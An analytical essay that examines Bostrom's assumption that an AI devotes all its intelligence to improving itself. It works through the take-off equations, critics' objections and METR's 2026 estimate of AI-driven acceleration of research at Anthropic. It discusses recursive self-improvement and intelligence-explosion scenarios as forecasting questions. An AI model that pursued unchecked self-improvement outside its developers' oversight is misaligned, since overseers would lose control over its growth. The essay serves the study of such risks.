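# The assumption that an AI applies all its intelligence to improving itself, and how to judge take-off forecasts that rest on it

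## What the assumption says and what it is for

An artificial intelligence that can improve itself might do so slowly or very quickly. One way to estimate the speed is to simplify drastically and assume that the AI does all the work of improving itself, without outside help, and spends all its intelligence on that work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this assumption in one sentence of a boxed mathematical aside in *Superintelligence* (2014). Combined with a guess about how hard the AI is to improve, the assumption gives a formula for the AI's growth. The formula then gives an estimate of the length of the take-off, which is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability.

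### The intelligence explosion

The idea behind the formula is older than the book. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

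Good's premises don't specify how long a round of design takes, how much better each machine is than the last, or what a designer needs besides intelligence. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, progress would level off. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of the returns as the open question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if its multiplication factor k, roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was only that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no reliance on the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed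 of a chain reaction therefore depends on the time each round takes as well as on the return per round.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or designs a successor, and the better system does the next round. Bostrom treats improving oneself and building a successor as equivalent for his purposes. The process has to continue past the first improvement. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500, and believes he has discovered compound interest. He has raised his income only once. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year, and the growth would compound. A program that optimizes its own code and then finds nothing more to improve has likewise gained only once. Under Bostrom's assumption, an AI's equivalent reinvestment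 rate is 100%, because it applies all its intelligence to improving itself.

Partial versions of the loop already exist. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lists AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve AI models.

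### Three speeds of take-off

Bostrom measures take-off from the point when a machine roughly matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country in 2014. Take-off ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual capacity of humanity. How long take-off lasts is a separate question from when it begins, so someone can think human-level AI is a century off and still expect a very quick take-off once it arrives.

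A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to train new experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could use existing institutions to deal with the problem but would not have time to build new ones. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations already in place. Bostrom's classes omit durations between days and months, though a chapter later he also counts weeks as fast. He thinks a fast or moderate take-off is more likely than a slow one, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

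### The equation

The case for that view rests on a short equation:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimization power, Bostrom's term for the quality-weighted effort, from any source, that goes into making the system more intelligent. R is recalcitrance, the amount of that effort each added unit of intelligence requires. Doubling optimization power doubles the rate of improvement, and doubling recalcitrance halves it.

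Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, that no units have followed. Recalcitrance is especially hard to measure, because Bostrom infers it from the effort spent on a system and the improvement that resulted. This makes the equation true by definition, so a forecast that uses it can be wrong only in its claims about O and R, in particular about how they change as the system gets smarter.

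Recalcitrance can rise or fall. In Bostrom's example of a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. Bostrom thinks an AI near the human level could make easy gains from better algorithms, more knowledge (a fast reader might absorb a library in weeks) and more hardware, which a project can buy.

Optimization power has three sources, and Bostrom adds them up:

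O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

O(system) is the AI's own effort. O(project) is the effort of the people building it. O(world) includes only the outside work that contributes to this system, such as university computer science or better chips from the semiconductor industry. A project is usually small compared with the world, but it can still supply more of the relevant effort because most of the world is working on other things. Bostrom mentions the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, as a project that may have had more relevant capability than everyone outside it.

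Adding the sources of effort together also assumes that each one helps but none is required. If one term in a sum falls to zero, the others still contribute as much as before. Whether AI research works this way, or whether some kinds of effort achieve little without others, is an empirical question.

With the three terms in place, Bostrom can define the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world together:

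O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

Before the crossover, Bostrom expects total effort to grow mainly because a promising system attracts money and researchers. After it, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each gain in capability contributes strongly to the next. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the crossover may be gradual, with the AI coming to outperform the outside researchers at more and more of the tasks.

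In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, proposes a more concrete test. A project has reached the crossover when its inputs are mostly its own outputs. Grace uses Google as an example. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is weak. A 10% gain in Google's products would make its employees close to 10% more productive only if Google supplied nearly everything they rely on. People disagree about how close an AI project is to that condition.

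### The sentence in Box 4

The assumption itself belongs to the first of two worked scenarios in Box 4, on pages 75 to 77 of the 2014 edition. Bostrom holds recalcitrance constant at some number k and then supposes that "all the optimization power that is applied comes from the AI itself". The other half of the sentence has the AI devoting itself entirely to the job: it "applies all its intelligence to the task of amplifying its own intelligence". Then O(system) = I, and the equation shrinks to

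dI/dt = I/k

with the solution I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth, and its pace depends wholly on k, to which Bostrom gives no value in the box.

The assumption simplifies the calculation by removing unknowns. A realistic calculation would need to account for how many engineers the project hires, how fast chips improve, and what other work the AI has to do. Leaving these out leaves only a feedback loop in which the AI's intelligence determines the effort that goes into making it more intelligent. Basic calculus is enough to work out how that loop behaves.

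The assumption combines two claims, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other. The first is that all the optimization power comes from the AI, so O(project) and O(world) are both zero. This is much stronger than assuming the AI has reached the crossover, when up to half the effort still comes from outside. The second is that the AI applies all its intelligence to improving itself, so s = 1, where s is the share of its capability that it devotes to self-improvement.

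If an AI's developers have all stopped working on it, but it spends most of its capacity answering customers' questions, it meets the first part of the assumption (the AI works alone) but not the second (it applies all its intelligence to improving itself). An AI that does nothing except research its own design, alongside a thousand human engineers, meets only the second part. Bostrom's other scenario in the box resembles the engineers' case. Outside effort continues at a constant level c while the AI adds I, for a total of c + I. Bostrom drops the claim that the AI works alone there, but still assumes that it applies all its intelligence to the work.

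The assumption has a third part, which Bostrom leaves unstated. In writing O(system) = I, he assumes that a unit of general intelligence, once applied, yields a unit of improving effort, meaning useful design work on AI systems. But general intelligence is a broad ability to solve problems, and an AI could become much better at law, languages and medicine without becoming much better at designing AI. Bostrom comes close to admitting this gap in an endnote in the same box, where he writes that the ability that matters most is the AI's skill at design work to improve itself.

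The growth curve keeps its shape as long as the effort that goes into improvement is proportional to intelligence. If each unit of intelligence always yielded 0.3 units of effort, the 0.3 would become part of the constant k. But if that ratio changes as the system grows, doubling the intelligence no longer doubles the effort, and the growth may not be exponential.

This is easy to overlook because "intelligence" is a loose term. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor finds three conceptions of it in the book, among them the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks and a measurable quantity on a single scale. The equation requires a quantity, but human-level AI, where the take-off begins, is more naturally defined by which tasks a machine can do.

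### How much weight Bostrom puts on it

Bostrom describes the two scenarios as "intended for illustration only" and adds that many other trajectories are possible. He defends a weaker claim, that the feedback that begins around the crossover tends strongly to make the take-off faster than it would otherwise have been. In the main text, he writes that the AI "might use some or all" of its capability to improve itself, which leaves the share s open.

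An endnote considers an AI project in complete isolation. Its O(world) is about zero, but it began with computers, scientific concepts and educated staff that it owes to the entire world economy and many centuries of development. A zero in the equation therefore means only that no outside help is arriving now. The project still depended on earlier help, and its stock of computers may not last.

Bostrom's critics mostly aim at the wider argument for a quick take-off and leave this sentence alone. Benthall even repairs it in passing. In Benthall's restatement an AI invests only some portion of its intelligence in itself, and outsiders contribute as well:

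dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

Here α stands for the AI's contribution per unit of intelligence and β for everyone else's effort. Growth is still exponential for any positive α, provided that α and k stay constant. So the word "all" in Bostrom's sentence affects how fast the explosion is, but not whether the model produces one. A critic therefore has good reason to challenge a different part of the model, and Benthall challenges its treatment of recalcitrance, R. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, growth flattens towards a straight line and there is no explosion. This is a fair point about the model, but Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first, and argues that a take-off could be fast even with moderately rising recalcitrance if optimization power grew quickly enough.

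Grace, who also doubts the argument, breaks it into ten steps, none of which requires an AI that works alone or applies all its intelligence to improving itself. The step Grace considers most controversial is that rapid progress before the crossover must either become explosive by itself or mean that the crossover is close. Grace names two critics of that step. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the world's capacity, and the writer Kevin Kelly expects slower processes to hold back faster thinking. Fodor agrees that superintelligence will probably come eventually, but devotes *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* to arguments against a fast take-off.

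It would be a mistake, then, to treat a refutation of the sentence as a refutation of Bostrom. A forecast is another matter. Someone who takes the exponential formula from the box, picks a value for k and reads off a date has turned an illustration into a premise, and has to defend every part of it. Anyone judging such a forecast should ask:

1. How long does the take-off last if the assumption holds in full, and how far does the answer depend on the value chosen for k?
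2. Who does the work of improving AI, and how much of it comes from the AI itself?
3. What share of the AI's capability goes into that work, when the same system could be earning money or doing other research?
4. What does improvement need besides intelligence? Computing power, experiments and data might be additional inputs or required ones.
5. How much longer or shorter does the take-off become when realistic figures replace each part of the assumption?
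6. Does the acceleration survive in economic models that include people and computing power from the start?

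## Calculating the take-off time when the assumption holds

Bostrom's Box 4 contains two calculations. The first holds recalcitrance constant at k, so the length of the take-off depends on k. The second lets recalcitrance fall as the AI improves, and the AI's intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. A reader needs only school algebra to check both calculations and to separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of the chosen recalcitrance.

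### Constant recalcitrance

In the equation dI/dt = I/k, k is a length of time. An AI that kept working at its present level of effort would double its intelligence in time k. But its effort grows as it improves, so it doubles sooner. Setting I to twice its starting value A in the solution I = A·e^(t/k) gives 2 = e^(t/k), so t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A thousandfold rise takes k × ln 1000, or about 6.9k, which is roughly the time for ten doublings.

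Every doubling takes equally long, because an AI that is twice as intelligent has twice as much to add before it doubles again but also puts in twice the effort.

Bostrom doesn't say what multiple of human intelligence counts as strong superintelligence, so a thousandfold rise is only a convenient threshold. A hundredfold rise takes 4.6k and a millionfold rise takes 13.8k, so making the threshold ten thousand times higher only triples the take-off time. The value of k affects the take-off time far more.

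| Value of k | One doubling | Thousandfold rise | Bostrom's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 69 seconds | fast |
| 1 day | 17 hours | 7 days | fast |
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 7 months | moderate |
| 1 year | 8 months | 7 years | moderate |
| 10 years | 7 years | 69 years | slow |

The assumption holds in full in every row, and nothing in the equation favours one row over another, so a forecaster has to get k from somewhere else. Bostrom suggests in the main text that doubling might take "mere seconds in some scenarios", if the AI improves at electronic speed. This could happen through better algorithms, or through an "overhang" of existing hardware or written knowledge that the AI can start using at once. Growth that depends on building computers or factories would take longer. The two faster routes are reasons to think k could be small, but they don't provide an estimate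 of it. An overhang also runs out, so a k based on one might hold for two or three doublings but not for ten.

A forecaster could instead measure k by timing a doubling for which the AI did all the work and dividing that time by 0.69. The forecast for a thousandfold rise would then be ten times the observed doubling time, so using the formula would add only the assumption that the pace will hold. If people did part of the work and the forecaster credits all of it to the AI, k will be too small and the predicted take-off too fast.

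### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential if its doubling time stays the same, although people often use the word to mean "very fast". The philosopher David Thorstad gives two examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Both count as slow take-offs in Bostrom's classification.

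In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In Yudkowsky's example, human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, then become programs running on the computers they design. The next doubling takes them 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so the one after that takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... comes to 36 months, at which point the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that research should go substantially faster if researchers can reinvest its results in their own speed, even if the details are wrong. He doesn't offer it as a realistic estimate.

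According to Thorstad, most authors who model an intelligence explosion use faster-than-exponential growth, because exponential growth is often too slow to produce one. Bostrom's other calculation also uses faster-than-exponential growth.

### Falling recalcitrance

This scenario begins before the AI can contribute much to its own design. People outside the system supply a constant effort c, and the system doubles in capacity every 18 months. If a constant effort produces exponential growth, each added unit of intelligence must be getting cheaper. Bostrom therefore sets R = 1/I, so that doubling the intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit. The equation becomes

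dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

and a doubling time of 18 months fixes c at ln 2 ÷ 18, or 0.0385 per month.

At the crossover the AI's own effort, I, has grown to equal c. Bostrom keeps the outside effort going and adds the AI's effort to it:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

Bostrom states the results without the working, but there is a short way to get them. Let p be the AI's fraction of the total effort, I/(c + I). The top of this fraction, I, grows at a relative rate of c + I per month. The bottom, c + I, increases by the same absolute amount but from a larger base, and its relative rate works out at I. A fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom, which here is (c + I) − I = c. So p grows at the constant rate c and doubles every 18 months. It starts at one half, because at the crossover the AI supplies half the effort:

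p = ½ × 2^(t/18)

When the AI's intelligence has doubled from c to 2c, p is 2/3, so 2^(t/18) = 4/3 and t = 7.5 months. When it has reached 1000c, p is 1000/1001 and t is 17.97 months, which Bostrom gives as 17.9. At 18 months p reaches 1, which requires I to be infinite because the denominator of p includes c.

The 18 months in the result is therefore just the doubling time that Bostrom assumed for human effort. If he had assumed that human effort doubled the system's capability every three years, the infinite value would have come three years after the crossover.

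Growth also accelerates sharply. The first four doublings take 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. The tenth takes less than a day, so all the design, training and testing it involves must fit into that time.

### What the assumption contributes

Bostrom's scenario with falling recalcitrance changes two things at once, because the AI no longer works alone and recalcitrance also changes. It therefore helps to set out all the combinations of effort and recalcitrance, including the rising recalcitrance that Benthall proposes. The AI applies all its intelligence to improving itself in every combination where the effort includes I.

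| Recalcitrance | Constant outside effort only (O = c) | AI alone (O = I) | Both (O = c + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | slower than linear | linear | tends to linear |
| Constant | linear | exponential | tends to exponential |
| Falls as 1/I | exponential | hyperbolic | hyperbolic |

The middle column applies the assumption in full, and it contains all three kinds of growth. Compared with constant outside effort, the assumption moves each row up one class. The reason can be seen from a general formula in Ord's paper for Forethought, in which growth at a rate proportional to I^r is linear if r is 0, exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. Having the AI's intelligence supply the effort adds 1 to r, falling recalcitrance adds another 1, and Benthall's rising recalcitrance subtracts 1. The infinite value in Box 4 therefore requires both the feedback and falling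 recalcitrance, but it doesn't require the AI to work alone.

Box 4 doesn't combine the full assumption with falling recalcitrance, but the result is easy to work out. If all outside help stopped at the crossover, the equation would be dI/dt = I², starting from I = c. The first doubling would take 13 months instead of 7.5, and I would become infinite after 1/c, or 26 months, instead of 18. Yudkowsky's chip example leads to the same equation if the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately. It takes 36 months rather than 26 only because the researchers wait for a complete doubling before they speed up.

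So assuming that the AI works alone makes this take-off slower, because it removes outside help. This is compatible with Grace's seemingly opposite result in *Superintelligence 6*, where a project that supplies all its own inputs reaches infinity much sooner than one that the world is helping. Grace sets both projects to grow at the same pace at first, which means that the unaided one must be better at improving itself. If the unaided AI in Bostrom's scenario started at the same pace as the aided one, it would reach infinity after 13 months.

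Anyone who fits such a model to the current pace of progress will get a shorter take-off if they attribute all of that pace to the AI than if they attribute half of it to people.

### Is recalcitrance really falling?

Bostrom bases the 18-month doubling on progress in software and on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (18 months in some versions). He concedes in an endnote that chipmakers also increased their spending and staff, so hardware alone would have improved more slowly with constant effort. He thinks the figure is more plausible once software is included.

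Thorstad rejects the calibration on two grounds. One is an economic estimate that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, from which Thorstad infers that recalcitrance has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per added unit, not per doubling. If capacity doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold between those dates, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell sharply, though not quite as fast as 1/I. If capacity counted as intelligence, r would be about 1.8 instead of 2, and growth would still be hyperbolic.

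Thorstad's other argument, that capacity isn't intelligence, is stronger. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, where exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grows the same way, each equal gain takes more computing power than the last, and the history of chips doesn't support Bostrom's hyperbola.

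The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess, is the logarithm of a more basic measure, a player's odds of winning, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in those odds. People often disagree about which scale is the natural one, and a forecast of a "thousandfold" rise means little unless the forecaster specifies the scale. A forecast that a quantity will become infinite at some date is less sensitive to this choice, because the quantity's logarithm becomes infinite at the same date.

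### What the infinite value means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real system to reach infinity. By the date when the model reaches infinity, some factor it leaves out must have become dominant. Bostrom expects the pattern to fail as the system nears the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. The growth had been real, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

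Physical limits might be very far away, but Ord identifies a limit that could apply much earlier, which is the time each round of improvement takes. If a round can't be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. In Bostrom's scenario, the last few doublings before the thousandfold mark would be the first to be delayed.

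### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky approaches the same problem without choosing a curve in advance. He focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to get faster computers, more computing power or better algorithms. He proposes to study an agent that is trying to improve itself as fast as it can, which is close to the second part of Bostrom's assumption. If even the maximum speed turned out to be slow, there would be little point in designing an AI that limits its own improvement.

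Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes, using the multiplication factor k from the nuclear reactor. (This k is unrelated to Bostrom's, and a larger value means faster growth, not slower.)

- With k below 1, the process fizzles out. Suppose the return on an amount of work w is only its logarithm. An AI that invests 1,000 units gains 6.908. If it reinvests that gain as well, the return rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
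- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that world output would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- With k well above 1 and short rounds, a single system improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

The AI that fizzles out reinvests everything it gains. Because full reinvestment can produce almost no growth, Yudkowsky wants evidence about the returns on reinvestment before anyone picks a formula.

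### When the clock starts

The 18 months are counted from the crossover, but Bostrom's take-off begins at human-level AI, which may come much earlier. In a separate example in the book, getting from human level to the crossover takes nine months, and getting from there to strong superintelligence takes another three.

The formula for p also applies before the crossover, provided that outside effort stays constant and recalcitrance follows the same pattern throughout. Since p doubles every 18 months, an AI that supplies a tenth of the total effort when it reaches human level needs 42 months to reach the crossover, and its whole take-off lasts about five years. If it supplies only a hundredth, the take-off lasts about ten years. Bostrom expects outside effort to rise during this period, which would shorten the take-off, but its length would still depend heavily on how much of the work the AI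 is doing at the start.

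## Finding out who does the work of improvement

The first part of Bostrom's assumption is that the AI does 100% of the work of improving itself. No developer had such an AI in late 2026, so a forecaster needs to know how far developers were from having one. The economist Robin Hanson argued, years before anyone could measure it, that a single project would struggle to supply even half of its own inputs. Measurements now exist for one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but only some of them are public.

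### Hanson's doubts about a self-sufficient project

Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and returned to it there in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*. He accepts that machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but he doubts there will be a "local explosion". In such an explosion, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would go, within weeks, from a system that usually loses to a single person to one that could take over the world.

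In Hanson's view, intelligence just means being good at many mental tasks on average, and a mind achieves this by containing many good parts, which he calls modules. A capable general system probably needs thousands of them, so there is no one place to improve it. People all over the world improve software by writing new modules, adapting old ones to slightly different uses and finding new ways to combine them. A team that makes an advance usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and the buyers build on the advance.

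To outgrow the world, a project has to innovate faster than everyone else put together, and Hanson can't see how a small one would. Better software makes it easier to write software, but this feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as the project. Secrecy would keep rivals from copying the project's advances, but it would also cost the project its revenue. Hanson compares Bostrom's scenario to a medieval prediction that a blacksmith would forge "industry" in his workshop and threaten the town with it. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

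Parts of Hanson's argument now look weak. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he argued from nine years as an AI researcher that the choice of overall design rarely matters much. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that get better at many tasks through the same training, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of separately built modules. The economic half of his argument has held up better. AI companies buy their chips from other firms, hire people trained at universities, and sell access to their models, so in Bostrom's terms O(world) is still well above zero.

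### Engelbart's tools and Google's search engine

If an AI that improves AI should cause an explosion, other tools that help people make better tools should have caused one too. *Superintelligence 6* recounts Hanson's example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart proposed that a team should build computer tools for its own use, then repeatedly use them to build better ones. His group produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext. The tools were excellent and the group used them in its own work, but its progress didn't explode. Other organisations took up the ideas, and the benefits spread across the computer industry.

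Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important component, the designers' brains. A mouse and a text editor help people record their thoughts and find them again, but Engelbart's team still had to design the next tool with the same brains. If an AI did the design work, each improvement would also improve the designer. Yudkowsky also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble exchanging improvements, which would keep a project's gains inside the project, while Hanson expected them to share and trade.

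Grace's Google example can be used to quantify this disagreement. In it, a 10% improvement in a tool saves only 0.05% of staff time, because only 0.5% of the work involves the tool. If researchers spend half their time writing code, a 10% improvement in an AI that writes it saves them about 5% of their time, a hundred times as much.

Engelbart's tools affected a small share of the thinking that went into the next tool, and Hanson expected the same of any one project's software. Yudkowsky expected an AI's share to approach 100%. The formula is consistent with both views, but it shows that measuring this share would help decide between them.

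### The limit set by unautomated work

Suppose a research project consists of 100 days of work, and AI makes 90 of those days instantaneous. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project runs ten times as fast and no faster. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/a)

Here f is the fraction of the work that AI accelerates, and a is the factor by which that fraction speeds up. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI did that 90% infinitely fast, f/a would fall to zero and the overall speed-up would reach its maximum of 10.

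The ceiling on the speed-up rises steeply as AI takes over the last human tasks. It is 2 times when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90%, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. A forecaster shouldn't expect a hundredfold acceleration when AI does 90% of research. But a modest speed-up at 90% doesn't mean the speed-up will stay modest, because automating half of the remaining work doubles the ceiling.

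The same limit applies to Bostrom's scenario with falling recalcitrance, where the tenth doubling takes less than a day. If each doubling needed even one week of human work that nothing else could replace, no doubling could take less than a week. The scenario is possible only if, by then, people are no longer involved or do only work that the AI doesn't have to wait for.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of the work stay in the same proportions after automation, but researchers can change those proportions. If code takes almost no effort to write, they might run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR who was giving a personal view, found a way to test how rigid the proportions are. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the company's shared code) eight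 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers would spend the freed time on the other work, get twice as much of it done, and need twice as much code to go with it.

An eightfold increase is therefore impossible under fixed proportions, if the extra code is worth as much as the old. AI may write longer code for the same job, but Kwa's rough correction for this still leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, which is more than double. The other explanation is that people now produce a lot of code they barely need. Kwa has seen this at METR, where someone might redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Some of the eightfold increase is probably such code, so the figure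 doesn't disprove the limit, but it suggests researchers can partly work around it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about who does the work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

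The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that includes every developer's models gives 1.4. Most of METR's team settled on "about twice as fast", but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

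This result depends heavily on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, based on the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely. METR saw their scores but didn't ask to try the models itself.

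The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its opening summary omitted this limit. The limit matters for a take-off forecast because choosing what to research is not a well-specified task. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant but doubts that anyone yet knows how well it carries over to more complex work.

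### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't a cause.

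New research methods can speed up progress as well. In an earlier study of four measures of AI capability, the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI needn't have done the research behind that acceleration, and a forecaster who treats every acceleration as self-improvement will count human inventions as the AI's work.

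METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. The estimate is also very hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to METR, the company wanted to keep rival developers from using these details to speed up their own work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind that finding either.

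The 80% is therefore an informed opinion from people who saw the data. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it shouldn't go into a model as a measurement. METR does say publicly that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that could lead to such contributions soon. For now, AI mostly makes human researchers faster. One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas.

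### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a year must bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar.

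On November 10, 2026, in the second amendment to the S-1 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

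Anthropic's models may have been close to the threshold for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had already crossed it by July 15. Anthropic said publicly in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

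The filing is less useful to a forecaster than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't disclose which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic's alternative test is whether a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This test matches the first part of Bostrom's assumption much more closely, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to meeting it.

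### Code, tasks and progress

The share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it does, and the speed-up in progress can be very different at the same company in the same month. People who report on AI research often treat these figures as interchangeable.

AI's share of the code is the highest of the three. Kwa estimates that in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. But we can learn almost nothing about the crossover from this share, because AI could write every line while people still decided what to write and which results to believe.

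The amount of code is more informative, but progress grows much less than the amount of code does. Kwa's simplest model assumes that code and other work each account for half of research and can partly replace each other. A researcher who produces eight times as much code, and no more of anything else, is then √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because the code varies in value. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa applies a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress grows with researchers' effort to the power 0.55. Even if all the code is good, so that productivity rises 2.8-fold, the formula gives only a 1.8-fold speed-up of research and development.

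The share of research tasks that AI does would be more useful than its share of the code, but nobody has a good figure for it, partly because it is hard to decide when AI has done a task. A model might run an experiment and write up the results, while a person still has to choose the question, check the answer and pick out the important finding. Those human steps then limit how fast the research goes, so a list of tasks that AI can attempt overstates what it can take over.

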